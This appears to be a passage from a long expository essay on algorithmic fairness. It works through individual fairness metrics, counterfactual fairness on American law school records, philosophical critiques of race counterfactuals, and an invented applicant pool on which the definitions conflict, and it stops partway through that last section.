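A lender has two loan offers and shows the better one only to people with strong credit, who make up 10% of group 1 and 90% of group 0. One can defend this because these people are more able to repay. But a lender that dislikes group 1 could replace the ordinary offer with a hostile message, which would drive away 90% of group 1 and only 10% of group 0. This would still satisfy the Lipschitz condition, since everyone with weak credit sees the same message.

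Adding demographic parity to the condition stops this, but it also prevents the lender from using what it knows about credit. Let p be the chance of seeing the better offer for someone with weak credit and q the chance for someone with strong credit. Equal rates require 0.9p + 0.1q = 0.1p + 0.9q, which is true only if p = q. Everyone then has the same chance of seeing the better offer, whatever their credit.

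Dwork and colleagues propose keeping the Lipschitz condition within each group but dropping it between groups, an approach they call "fair affirmative action". A program first assigns each member of group 1 a lottery over stand-ins from group 0. The stand-ins must collectively match the make-up of group 0, similar members of group 1 must get similar lotteries, and the total distance between people and their stand-ins must be as small as possible. The company then solves the original linear program for group 0 alone, with a loss function that also counts the lender's gains and losses on group 1. Each member of group 1 receives the treatment of a stand-in drawn from their lottery. The company can also leave group 1 out of the loss function, so that the lender has no say in how its members are treated.

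In the example, the ten people in group 1 with strong credit get stand-ins with strong credit. Each of the 90 with weak credit has an eight-in-nine chance of a strong stand-in, so that the stand-ins match group 0. If the lender still shows the better offer only to the strong members of group 0, about 90 of the 100 people in group 1 will see it, the same rate as in group 0. Someone with weak credit thus has an 89% chance of seeing the better offer in group 1 and no chance in group 0.

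Dwork and colleagues defend this as fair by arguing that comparisons between groups may be less reliable than comparisons within a group. They also mention a philosophy of affirmative action which holds that the metric misses potential people lacked the resources to develop, so one should compare the strongest members of one group with the strongest of the other. Someone who accepts this could adjust the metric until the two groups are close together. But anyone who thinks the credit records already measure what matters will see the 89% as favouritism, and this disagreement can't be settled mathematically.

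### Who supplies the metric?

Fairness through awareness assumes that somebody has a metric, a number for how similar each pair of people is. Dwork and colleagues call obtaining this metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They point out that lenders already use something like it when they compare credit scores. But Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, warn that credit scores might encode past discrimination, in which case people would have to supply better judgments of similarity.

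Kim and colleagues try to use very few of those judgments. A panel of experts rates a random sample of pairs, and the company never learns the rest of the metric. The company checks a large collection of "comparison sets", each containing many pairs, rather than every pair of people. In every set, the average difference in treatment must be no greater than the average distance, plus a small tolerance. Comparing all Black applicants with all white applicants would protect few people, because a lender could meet this requirement while treating qualified members of one group worse than unqualified members of the other. The collection therefore has to include many narrower sets, such as all those that a short series of yes-or-no questions can pick out.

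The number of expert ratings needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so checking a million sets takes roughly twice as many ratings as checking a thousand. When the people in a set are alike, the guarantee comes close to the original condition. If the average distance in a set and the tolerance are both 0.01, then in at least 80% of its pairs the two people's scores differ by no more than their distance plus 0.1. Small groups are at a disadvantage because every set needs enough pairs in the sample, and individuals can't be sure that the pairs they belong to are among the 80%.

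Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, approximates the metric by questioning a "fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field. People can say whether Ana is more like Ben or Cleo much more easily than they can say that two applicants are 0.37 apart, so the method mostly uses comparisons. It takes one person as a reference point, uses comparisons to rank everyone else by distance from that person, and requires numerical distances at only a few points in the ranking. Ranking 1,000 people takes about 10,000 comparisons.

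If Ben is 0.2 from the reference person and Cleo 0.5, the two must be at least 0.3 apart. They could be further apart, but underestimating the distance is safe because it only makes the Lipschitz condition stricter. Using several reference people and keeping the largest estimate for each pair improves the approximation. The basic method assumes that the arbiter is consistent and never changes their mind, and that multiple arbiters all agree. A relaxed version lets the arbiter give somewhat inaccurate numbers and call some comparisons too close to decide.

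Other researchers avoid the metric. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) describes methods that rely instead on someone who can recognise a violation when they see one.

The most recent work, *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026), uses only the easy questions and allows for wrong answers. It assumes that judges err more often when the two distances are nearly equal, and that the metric is a weighted distance between people's recorded features, so only the weights need to be found. Its algorithm makes a rough estimate of the weights and improves it step by step, and the paper proves that the result approaches the true metric as the number of people and steps grows. The method was tested on five datasets, including records of credit card defaults, by training a model to be fair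 under the learned metric. The model's measured fairness under the learned metric and under the true one differed by less than 1%.

Olson and colleagues, however, simulated the judges rather than asking people those questions, and they generated the "true" metric at random. They used half of all possible questions, or about 840,000 answers for each artificial dataset of 120 people. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a metric from plentiful, noisy answers. It does not test whether people have a consistent metric in mind or how many questions they would be willing to answer.

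Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, objects that people share biases, many of them unconscious, and that averaging over more judges will not remove these. If every judge places Black applicants 0.1 too far from equally qualified white applicants, the average of a thousand judges will still be off by 0.1, and a good learning algorithm will reproduce the error. Ilvento's arbiter is free only of *explicit* bias, so it may still have unconscious biases. Fleisher suggests pairing a learned metric with a comparison of group rates, which might reveal a bias that nobody noticed in the individual judgments.

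### Is similar treatment enough?

Fleisher's other objections would apply even to unbiased judges. One is that people can receive similar treatment and all be treated unfairly. A college that rejects every applicant satisfies the Lipschitz condition, as does a court that raises every defendant's risk score by the same amount for no reason. The condition also limits the size of a difference in treatment but not its direction. Ana, Ben and Cleo could have chances of 0%, 10% and 40%, so that the best card would go mostly to Cleo, the visitor least suited to it. Only the bank's own interest prevents this, because it would lose money.

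A defender might reply that universal rejection is wrong in some other way, perhaps unjust but not unfair. Fleisher finds this unconvincing because a rejected applicant could correctly call it unfair. A narrower defence is consistent with *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues), which argues that notions of fairness should rest on comparisons and that any failure of individual fairness should leave finite evidence. A violation of the Lipschitz condition can be shown with just two people. Universal rejection yields no such pair, so on this view the college needs a second rule about how well it must treat everyone, and similar treatment is one requirement of fairness rather than its definition.

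Fleisher also argues that the definition is circular. One college trains a model on records shaped by racism, and the model rates white applicants higher because they do succeed more often in a hostile environment. Another college adds points to Black applicants' test scores, so that a Black applicant with 1250 counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Both colleges can produce a metric under which they treat similar people similarly. We can judge which college is fair only if we already know which uses of race are fair. Fleisher accepts that a metric could still be a useful way to collect such judgments and apply them consistently. That seems right, and it is close to the public metric, continually revised by society, that Dwork and colleagues asked for.

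A single number may not always be able to represent those judgments. Fleisher imagines an admissions committee comparing Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, with Claire, who has won science competitions. They have the same grades and test scores, and the committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and gains 20 points. Her new application is clearly better than her old one, but the committee still can't decide. If being undecided means that both applicants are equally far from an ideal student, then Bridget's application must be as far from the ideal as Claire's old one and as far as her new one, even though Claire's new application is closer than her old one. No set of distances can meet all three conditions.

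The argument treats distance from an ideal student as a measure of merit, but a similarity metric need not measure merit. Dwork and colleagues note that a credit score looks like a measure of quality because it has one dimension, and that this interpretation is no longer clear when a metric combines several attributes. Bridget and Claire could be 0.3 apart without either being better. Somebody would still have to justify 0.3 rather than 0.1, and there may be no right answer if charity work and scientific talent have no common measure. A committee that could agree only on a range might use the lower end, since underestimates are safe, but it would then be choosing the distance out of caution rather than measuring it.

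### Individuals against groups

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) argues that the real disagreement between supporters of individual fairness and supporters of group fairness is about why the groups differ. Many researchers assume that the two kinds of fairness conflict. The typical complaint comes from a man who loses a job interview to a slightly less qualified woman because the employer wanted to interview men and women at equal rates.

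Suppose a college believes group A's test scores are 100 points lower on average because its members face more adversity. It can require equal admission rates or use a metric that treats a 1500 from group A as similar to a 1600 from group B. Either way, an applicant from group B may lose a place to someone with a lower score. If the college instead believes the difference comes from free choices, it can use raw scores in its metric, or it can use a group measure called equal calibration, which requires predictions to be equally reliable for both groups but allows unequal admission rates. Each belief can therefore be applied through either an individual metric or a group measure, and the two conflict only when they reflect different beliefs.

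Binns also denies that individual fairness treats people as individuals. Legal philosophers use the term "individualised justice" for the idea that a decision-maker should judge each case without generalising from earlier ones. A model with a similarity metric still gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, so it sorts people into very small groups.

Binns argues persuasively that the two kinds of measure do not express rival moral principles, but the earthmover result shows how much they can still conflict in practice. An adjusted metric guarantees equal rates only if the adjustment closes the whole distance between the groups. If a college attributes 100 points of a 150-point gap to adversity and the rest to choice, its metric permits unequal rates, which demographic parity forbids. Binns's two beliefs are the extremes, and most institutions probably hold a view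 in between. A metric can also conflict with conditional demographic parity.

### What the metric may know about group membership

The metric may use the protected attribute, A, or ignore it. Ignoring A caused the error in the example of the engineers and economists, but using it can allow discrimination to go undetected. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, imagine a Black and a white defendant who are identical in every other respect, and a model that rates only the Black defendant as high-risk. The model fails the fairness test if the metric ignores race, because the distance between the defendants is then zero, but it might pass if the metric includes race and places them far enough apart.

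Nguyen and colleagues also showed 234 members of the public 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland with very similar criminal histories but opposite risk predictions. Some participants saw only the criminal histories, and others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age. If more people had called the opposite predictions fair when shown an attribute, that would have been a reason to leave it out of the metric. The share of "fair" ratings was 54% without any of these attributes, 56% with race, 54% with sex and 58% with age, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the metric should include age and sex and ignore race.

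The experiment gives little support to that conclusion, which rests mostly on legal and moral arguments. The 54% result is more striking, since even people who saw only criminal histories usually thought it fair to treat "similar" defendants in opposite ways. In one pair, both defendants had 15 earlier arrests, but one had a single conviction and the other had two. The participants may have thought the second conviction mattered more than the metric allowed, or they may not have accepted that similar people must get similar predictions.

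Adjusting scores for group membership to put unequal scorers on a level always separates some equal scorers too, and anyone who wants the first effect has to defend the second. For example, adding 150 points to Black applicants' scores brings a Black applicant with 1250 level with a white applicant with 1400, but it also puts a Black applicant with 1400 ahead of a white applicant with the same score.

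The people who write the metric may need to know A even if the lender does not. Kim and colleagues point out that a regulator could use sensitive records to rate how similar pairs of people are, while the lender trains its model without those records. Fair affirmative action requires more group information, because the company must know every visitor's group before it can assign a stand-in.

The Lipschitz condition requires no theory of how race or sex affects a person's life, whether or not the metric uses A, but the people who choose the metric's numbers may need one. For example, a college that adds 100 points to an applicant's score to account for adversity is estimating what that applicant would have scored without it. That estimate is a causal claim, and a similarity metric cannot record the reasons for it.

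## Forecasting law school grades: counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness requires a college that adjusts test scores for adversity to write its causal assumptions as equations, which other people can then dispute. Kusner and colleagues wrote such equations using the records of American law students. They wanted to predict first-year grades from test scores and earlier grades, but believed race and sex had already distorted both predictors.

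### Equations that run one way

A causal model has one equation for each observable variable, which computes that variable from its causes, including any background variables. Researchers often draw the model as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect and no loops.

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, give a small example inspired by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority uses people's income, on a scale from 0 to 1, to predict who has committed fraud. Nationality, N, is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and it affects income:

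income = 0.5 + 0.2N + U

U stands for everything else that affects a person's income. The equation describes cause and effect in only one direction, unlike an equation in algebra. Changing someone's nationality would change their income, but a pay rise would not change their nationality.

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged, much as an experimenter randomly chooses who gets a drug. To work out what would have happened to a particular person, the modeller combines an intervention with the facts about that person, in three steps called abduction, action and prediction.

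Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, and the authority's model gives him a 20% chance of having committed fraud. Abduction infers the background variables from the facts. Since 0.9 = 0.5 + 0.2 + U, Bob's U is 0.2. Action intervenes by setting N to 0. Prediction recomputes whatever depends on N while keeping Bob's U, so his income becomes 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7. The fraud model is fair to Bob if it also gives an immigrant with an income of 0.7 a 20% risk. A model that assigns higher risk to lower incomes would fail, even if nationality is not one of its inputs.

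Bob's facts determine U exactly, but often the facts only narrow U down, so abduction gives a probability for each possible value. This is why the definition compares the probabilities of a decision in the actual and counterfactual worlds.

The imaginary Berkeley committee that tossed a coin for each applicant, admitting men on heads and women on tails, is fair under that wording. Each woman had an even chance of admission and would have had the same chance if she had been a man. Kusner and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which the committee fails, because it requires the actual and counterfactual decisions to match. They prefer the weaker version, partly because they find it unclear whether adding independent chance to a decision makes it unfair. The weaker version still requires more than equal chances on average. A committee that favoured men from one school and women from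 another could give men and women equal chances on average, but it would fail if the applicants' files recorded their schools.

### Which inputs are safe?

A descendant of the protected attribute A is any variable that A influences, directly or through other variables. Kusner and colleagues prove that any decision computed only from non-descendants of A is counterfactually fair, because changing A doesn't change those variables and so doesn't change the decision.

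Read literally, this would let a bank use the race of an applicant's mother, because the mother's race influences the applicant's and not the other way round. Kusner and colleagues reply that the fault would lie in the list of protected attributes, which should include the mother's race if it includes the applicant's.

A decision may also use descendants of A if the influence of A cancels out, as it did for the car insurer, which could work out a driver's aggression, U, from race, A, and a preference for red cars, X. A more general version, with Y for accidents, is

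X = αA + βU and Y = γU

The insurer does not have to measure aggression or know the coefficients. If it runs an ordinary linear regression of accidents on both colour and race, it gets

Ŷ = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU

and the race term exactly removes the effect of race on colour. If it leaves race out, the regression gives colour a weight of βγv_U / (α²v_A + β²v_U), where v_A and v_U are the variances of A and U. With every coefficient equal to 1, two groups of equal size (so v_A = 0.25) and v_U = 1, that weight is 0.8. The group that likes red cars is one point higher on X, so the insurer expects its accident rate to be 0.8 higher, when there is no difference at all.

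Adding race works here only because race has no effect on accidents. Suppose instead that a university predicts success after graduation, and that discrimination holds women back: Y = γU + ηA. A regression on X and A will then reproduce the ηA term and lower its predictions for women. A similar problem arises when a city predicts crime from arrest records. Segregation has tied race to neighbourhood, and neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests, so including race as an input does not remove its effect from the forecast.

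Kusner and colleagues therefore first estimate each person's background variables from the causal model, then train a predictor on those estimates and any non-descendants of A.

### 21,790 law students

The Law School Admission Council, which runs the LSAT entrance exam, had surveyed 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The records included each student's race, sex, LSAT score, grade-point average (GPA) before law school and average grade in the first year. Kusner and colleagues trained their models on 80% of the students and tested them on the rest. They set out three levels of assumption, each stronger than the one before.

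Level 1 uses only recorded features that are not descendants of race or sex. It requires little causal knowledge, but no features qualified here because Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex affect all the scores.

Level 2 adds a background variable called "knowledge", which is independent of race and sex. Knowledge, race and sex influence GPA, LSAT score and first-year grades. A statistical program estimates each student's knowledge, and the predictor uses only that estimate.

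Level 3 splits each score into a part due to race and sex and a remainder that is independent of both:

GPA = constant + effect of race + effect of sex + ε_G

LSAT = constant + effect of race + effect of sex + ε_L

The remainders, ε_G and ε_L, are the predictor's inputs. Statisticians call the estimates of such remainders residuals.

Kusner and colleagues compared these predictors with two ordinary ones using root-mean-square error (RMSE), which measures the typical gap between predicted and actual grades and gives extra weight to large errors.

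| Predictor | Inputs | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Level 2 | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Level 3 | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

Level 3's error is 5% larger than the full model's, and level 2's is 6% larger. The comparison omits the error from guessing the average grade for everyone, so one cannot tell how much of the full model's predictive power remains, even though the increases look small. Some of the loss is also intended. Kusner and colleagues think race and sex distort first-year grades too, so a fair predictor should miss the part of those grades that comes from this distortion.

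### One student's residuals

Dana, an invented Black woman, has a GPA of 3.1 and an LSAT score of 152. Suppose the fitted equations predict a GPA of 2.9 and a score of 148 for Black women, and 3.3 and 156 for white women. Dana's residuals are +0.2 and +4. If the predictor adds 0.5 for each point of the GPA residual and 0.05 for each point of the LSAT residual, it predicts a first-year grade 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.3 above average.

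In the counterfactual world, Dana is white and keeps her residuals, so her GPA is 3.5 and her LSAT score 160. The school subtracts the averages for white women, gets +0.2 and +4 again, and makes the same prediction. A predictor that applied the same weights to the raw scores would have raised her forecast by 0.6.

The method can treat applicants with the same scores differently. An actual white woman with a GPA of 3.1 and an LSAT score of 152 has residuals of −0.2 and −4, so the school would place her 0.3 below average. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence. Their definition compares each applicant only with their own counterfactual self, and two applicants with equal scores but different races have different background variables. The white applicant could object that the background variables differ only if the model's equations are correct, and that she has been asked to take those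 equations on trust.

Subtracting group averages also leaves both groups with the same average forecast, which is why some researchers claim that counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity.

### Fair in an assumed world

To test for fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that their level 2 model was the true one. They fitted it to the data, used it to generate scores for students with their actual race and sex and with one of these changed, and checked whether the two ordinary predictors' forecasts differed. Changing race shifted the full predictor's forecasts, and shifted the unaware predictor's forecasts less. Changing sex had little effect on either, because in the fitted model sex had little influence on GPA and almost none on the LSAT.

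Kusner and colleagues anticipate the objection that their method is bound to do well when tested under its own assumptions. They answer that machine learning researchers usually assess causal methods this way, and that the open question is how well a method works with limited data. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a demonstration, but it means that nobody has tested whether the predictions were fair to any of the 21,790 students. The students had also already been admitted, while a school would use the predictor on applicants, among whom race and test scores may be related differently.

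The paper's supplement shows how much a judgement of fairness can depend on a background variable. Kusner and colleagues modelled 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014 using race and a single hidden factor, independent of race, that they labelled "Criminality". Police arrested 12.1% of the white men they stopped and 19.8% of the Black Hispanic men. Under the model, any decision based on "Criminality" alone is fair with respect to race. Kusner and colleagues say that the model has no solid theoretical basis and that they use it as an illustration. Someone less careful could use the label to treat whatever the police reacted to as a trait of the men they stopped.

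### Equations that no data can check

Some parts of a causal model can be tested. For example, if the level 3 equations are right, the residuals should be unrelated to race. But Kusner and colleagues concede that no evidence, even from an experiment that intervened on every variable, could fully confirm the equations, because infinitely many sets of equations produce the same data.

In the model above, a Black woman's LSAT score is 148 + ε and a white woman's is 156 + ε. A rival model makes the white woman's score 156 − ε and reverses the sign of the remainders in the other equations too. If scores are spread symmetrically around each group's average, the two models predict the same data. But Dana did better than most Black women, so under the rival model she would have done worse than most white women had she been white. Her GPA would have been 3.1 and her LSAT score 152. Her counterfactual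 self would then be 0.3 below average under the residual method, so a predictor that is fair under one model is unfair under the other. No observation could show which model is right, because nobody can observe Dana both as a Black woman and as a white woman.

Few people would believe the rival model, because it is hard to see why the same ability should help a Black woman and hurt a white one. Less extreme alternatives are more worrying. For instance, being white might have raised the scores of strong students more than those of weak ones, in which case adding eight points to everybody's score would be wrong.

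Kusner and colleagues recommend treating the untested parts of a model as conjectures and revising them when new data contradict them. They also point to their later work on making a predictor approximately fair under several rival models at once. *FairPFN* (2025) notes that the original framework requires full knowledge of the causal model. Since such knowledge is rare, *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) lists methods that work with a partial causal graph or none.

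Valério and colleagues instead measure how much an audit depends on the graph. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs, so they use an algorithm to search for those that fit the data and obey any restrictions an expert imposes. They rerun the audit under each graph it finds and report the spread of the results. In a simulation with a logistic regression, the average variance of the counterfactual scores fell from 0.0126 with no restrictions to 0.0006 when they specified that A came before the other two variables.

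When they forbade any effect of A on one of those variables, the variance fell further, to 0.0001, and the measured discrimination fell as well. A narrow margin of error can therefore come from the auditor's assumptions rather than from the data. Their procedure also deals only with which arrows exist, so it would not reveal a choice between equations like the two for Dana, which share the same arrows.

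### Could Dana have been white?

Counterfactual fairness assumes that "Dana, had she been white" describes somebody. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that lawyers and social scientists wrongly treat race like a drug given to one of two otherwise identical patients. Statisticians had long objected that no experimenter can change a person's race, an obstacle that Kohler-Hausmann regards as practical, with practical solutions. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy put on white make-up to see how New York would treat him as a white man.

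Her own objection is that such an experiment changes only the signs of race. On the constructivist view, which she says most academics and judges profess, racial categories come from slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law. This history gives the signs their meaning and affects how people interpret everything else about a person, so there are no "otherwise identical" people who differ only in race. She also calls discrimination a "thick" ethical concept, one that both describes and judges an act. She therefore thinks that measuring cause and effect cannot establish discrimination without a moral theory of what is wrong with the act.

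Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the argument to causal graphs. An intervention assumes modularity, which means that one can change one mechanism in the graph and leave the rest as they are. In their example, a graph shows being Catholic as a cause of belief in the Pope's infallibility and attendance at Sunday Mass. Under modularity, all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a temple and "Catholic" would keep its current meaning. That is absurd because Mass and the Pope are part of what constitutes Catholicism, as hydrogen and oxygen constitute water.

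Hu and Kohler-Hausmann take the same view of sex. Women's lower rate of applying to mathematics departments is part of what being a woman means socially, so a causal graph cannot represent it as a separate effect of sex. They compare sex with attached earlobes. An admissions officer who turned away people with attached earlobes would be irrational or unkind, but would not be discriminating in the legal sense, because earlobes have no social importance. Acting on sex is discriminatory because of the social patterns that a causal graph separates from it.

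This problem is worst for a test of the *direct* effect of sex, which has to hold those patterns fixed. Counterfactual fairness lets them change, so when Dana becomes white, her GPA and LSAT score change too. But it requires something about Dana that race has not affected, such as the "knowledge" in level 2. If race affected which schools taught her and what she hoped to become, it is hard to say what knowledge she would have had regardless of race. The equations assign it a value by assuming that it is independent of race.

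Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, criticise the law school example. They compare three views of race. Sceptics say that races do not exist, so there is nothing to change. Constructivists keep the concept to fight injustice, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that a model can vary it apart from that purpose. This leaves the view that race is a biological attribute, which they reject as scientifically outdated.

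Part of their criticism is mistaken, because they describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything else about a person the same, when it keeps only what race does not influence. They also rule out constructivism too quickly. A category with a social origin can still affect exam results, just as nationality has effects in the tax example. Their practical advice is harder to dispute. They want designers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it and what is left out when it is turned into a variable.

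Kusner and colleagues anticipated such objections. They call it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, and they treat an intervention on race as shorthand for several narrower ones, each of which may be possible alone even if nobody could carry out all of them together. For example, changing the names on job applications intervenes on "race perception". Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that there is no agreed perception of race either. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) observe that most causal researchers now define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race and commonly equate it with disparate treatment, so these researchers' studies could establish or discredit discrimination claims in court.

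Perceived race is the wrong component of race to use in the law school example. A name on a form can affect how an admissions officer reads Dana's file, but the equations for GPA and LSAT describe how race affected her over some twenty years of housing, schooling and other people's expectations. Experiments with names don't measure those effects.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) offer a different reply in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object because it is crimson, and equally because it is red. Changing whether the object is red requires changing its shade, but redness is still a cause, described at a higher level. In their account, race relates to a person's social and natural attributes as red relates to crimson. Changing race requires changing some of those attributes, so modularity fails between the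 two levels. This is not a problem, because variables from the two levels don't belong in the same graph.

This seems a good answer to the claim that something socially constructed cannot be a cause. It is less helpful to a modeller who needs a number, because many different changes to the lower-level attributes count as changing someone from Black to white, just as an object can stop being red by turning cyan or turquoise. The bird treats all blues alike, but a law school may not treat all white Danas alike, since one who grew up in the same neighbourhood might have scored 154 and one from a richer neighbourhood 160. Mossé and colleagues agree that choosing which comparison matters requires a moral judgment, and they value their framework because it requires that judgment to be explicit.

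### Allowing some paths

Several researchers thought it too strict to forbid every influence of A on the decision. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a sceptical attitude from a benevolent one. A sceptic objects to any path from A to the decision that doesn't pass through a "resolving variable", which is a variable that A influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. Department choice at Berkeley might be a resolving variable. Someone benevolent accepts any path that doesn't pass through a proxy for A.

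Kilbertus and colleagues also avoid intervening on race or sex by intervening on the proxy. Suppose employers have reacted to applicants' names, P, and this has affected the applicants' work records, X:

X = αA + βP + N

Here N is a background variable. If a firm's score is λ_P P + λ_X X, setting λ_P = −βλ_X reduces the score to λ_X(αA + N). The name then has no overall effect on the score, although A may still affect it by other routes. If the firm had only left the name out, the name would still have affected the score through the work record.

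Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute along "disallowed" paths. Which paths are disallowed depends on the job. A fitness test that more men than women pass may be a proper basis for hiring in construction but not in accountancy. They quote an American appeals court that asked whether an employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". For a female job applicant, this means comparing the actual decision with the one she would have received had she been a man with her actual qualifications. They set limits on the disallowed effect, look for the "fair world" closest to the observed data that meets those limits, and make their predictions in that world.

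Kusner and colleagues give a path-dependent version of their definition and apply it to Berkeley. They would let the university use an applicant's choice of department if the applicant controlled that choice, but the Senate's 1970 report makes that doubtful. Deciding which paths to allow is the same kind of decision as choosing the explanatory variable in conditional demographic parity. A causal graph does not make the decision easier, but it shows which influences are being excused, which a table of admission rates cannot show.

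Path-specific methods do not answer Kohler-Hausmann's objection. As an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) points out, the modeller still switches race between white and Black at the top of a diagram and traces the effects down. These methods also depend on modularity more heavily than the basic definition does, because they need to separate race from each of its supposed effects.

### Leaving race as it is

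Loftus, who co-wrote "Counterfactual Fairness", has since proposed an approach that keeps each person's race fixed. In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024), Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich ask what else would have had to be different for the person to get another outcome. Such a "backtracking" counterfactual changes the background variables and leaves every equation intact. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) gave the first formal account of backtracking within causal models and presented it as a complement to interventions.

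In a hiring example from Bynum and colleagues, a firm offers a job to anyone who belongs to the majority or is qualified. Suppose 30% of each group is qualified. All the possible versions of a minority applicant who get the job are qualified. For a majority applicant, only 30% are, because the unqualified versions get the job too. The firm is unfair because only minority applicants need qualifications to get an offer, and seeing this doesn't require imagining the minority applicant as a member of the majority. Bynum and colleagues generalize this into a rule that, for a given outcome, the distribution of circumstances that could lead a person to it should match the distribution for the whole population.

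Someone has to choose which circumstances count as a person's opportunities. Bynum and colleagues tested four predictors on 5,000 of the law students, including a level 3 predictor and one that made random predictions. When they counted LSAT scores among the opportunities, none of the four satisfied the rule. Even the random predictor failed, because the groups' scores differ whichever predictor the school uses. Bynum and colleagues conclude that fairness would then require changing whatever made the scores unequal. That may be true of society, but a criterion that no predictor can meet can't help a law school choose between predictors.

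Backtracking answers the modularity objection because it involves no intervention. The equations for LSAT and GPA still include race, though a modeller may read them as describing a correlation. But as *Backtracking Counterfactuals* acknowledges, backtracking cannot show which variable causes which, so it is of little use for finding out whether race caused a decision.

### What the modeller must know about A

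A modeller at level 2 or 3 must treat A as a cause and have every student's race and sex in the training data. The school also needs this information for each new applicant, since it must know that Dana is a Black woman to subtract the average for Black women from her score. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that variants of counterfactual fairness cannot be applied directly when such data are incomplete.

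Level 1 is the exception because its predictor needs no record of anyone's race. It uses only non-descendants of A, which are inputs that race has not influenced, and the law school data had none.

Dana's residual also depends on the categories on the form. If the school put her in a broader group with an average LSAT score of 150, her residual would fall from 4 to 2, and she would get less credit for doing well in spite of her circumstances. In the equations, A is a cause with one effect per category, which assumes that everyone who ticks the same box gained or lost the same number of points.

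## A pool of 2,000 applicants on which the definitions conflict

A law school can only guess how much race or sex has changed an applicant's scores. In an invented pool of applicants, we can set the exact effect of group membership and make it the same for everyone. If the three definitions still conflict there, the conflict does not come from bad data or a doubtful causal model.

Two groups, M and F, each send 1,000 applicants to a training programme. Ability, U, runs from 1 to 10, with 100 people at each level in each group. It is a background variable, so a person would have the same ability in the other group. Members of M had better schooling, which added four points to their scores on an entrance test:

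score = U for members of F

score = U + 4 for members of M

A score of 8 or more earns a certificate. Members of M need an ability of 4 to get one and members of F need an ability of 8, so 700 members of M and 300 members of F hold certificates. The programme knows each applicant's group and score.

Rule 1 accepts everyone with a certificate and nobody else. Rule 2 is a lottery that gives an applicant of ability U a (U − 1)/9 chance of a place, rising from 0 at ability 1 to 1 at ability 10.

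| Ability | People in each group | M's scores | F's scores | Rule 1 accepts | Rule 2 accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 300 | 5 to 7 | 1 to 3 | Nobody | 11% of each group |
| 4 to 7 | 400 | 8 to 11 | 4 to 7 | All of M, none of F | 50% of each group |
| 8 to 10 | 300 | 12 to 14 | 8 to 10 | Everybody | 89% of each group |

### Where each rule passes and fails

Rule 1 does not use group membership. It satisfies conditional demographic parity when the certificate is the explanatory variable, because it accepts every certificate holder and rejects everyone else in both groups. But it accepts 70% of M and 30% of F overall, and it is not counterfactually fair. It accepts the 400 members of M with abilities from 4 to 7 and rejects the 400 members of F with the same abilities. Each of these 800 people, 40% of the pool, would have received the opposite decision in the other group.

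Rule 2 cannot work without knowing each applicant's group. A score of 8 may belong to a member of M with ability 4 or a member of F with ability 8, so the programme has to subtract four points from M's scores to recover U, much as the law school worked with residuals. The rule is counterfactually fair because a person's ability would be the same in the other group. It accepts half of each group but fails conditional demographic parity:

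| | Rule 1, M | Rule 1, F | Rule 2, M | Rule 2, F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate holders | 100% | 100% | 67% | 89% |
| Everyone else | 0% | 0% | 11% | 33% |
| Whole group | 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

Under Rule 2, F's rate is 22 points higher both among applicants with the certificate and among those without it, but the groups' overall rates are equal. This is another case of Simpson's paradox.

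An auditor who compared applicants with identical scores would find an even larger gap. At a score of 8, Rule 2 gives a member of M a 33% chance of acceptance and a member of F a 78% chance. The law school's method similarly gave different forecasts to applicants with equal scores. A counterfactually fair rule can produce a gap even without a lottery. Accepting everyone with an ability of 6 or more would be counterfactually fair, but it would accept 71% of M's certificate holders and all of F's.

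### What the similarity metric counts

Fairness through awareness permits either rule, depending on the metric. Suppose the metric puts two applicants at distance 0 if both or neither have certificates, and at distance 1 otherwise. Rule 1 then passes because it gives the same result to any two applicants at distance 0. Rule 2 fails because members of M with abilities of 4 and 10 both hold certificates, but it gives them chances of 33% and 100%.

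Now suppose the metric counts ability:

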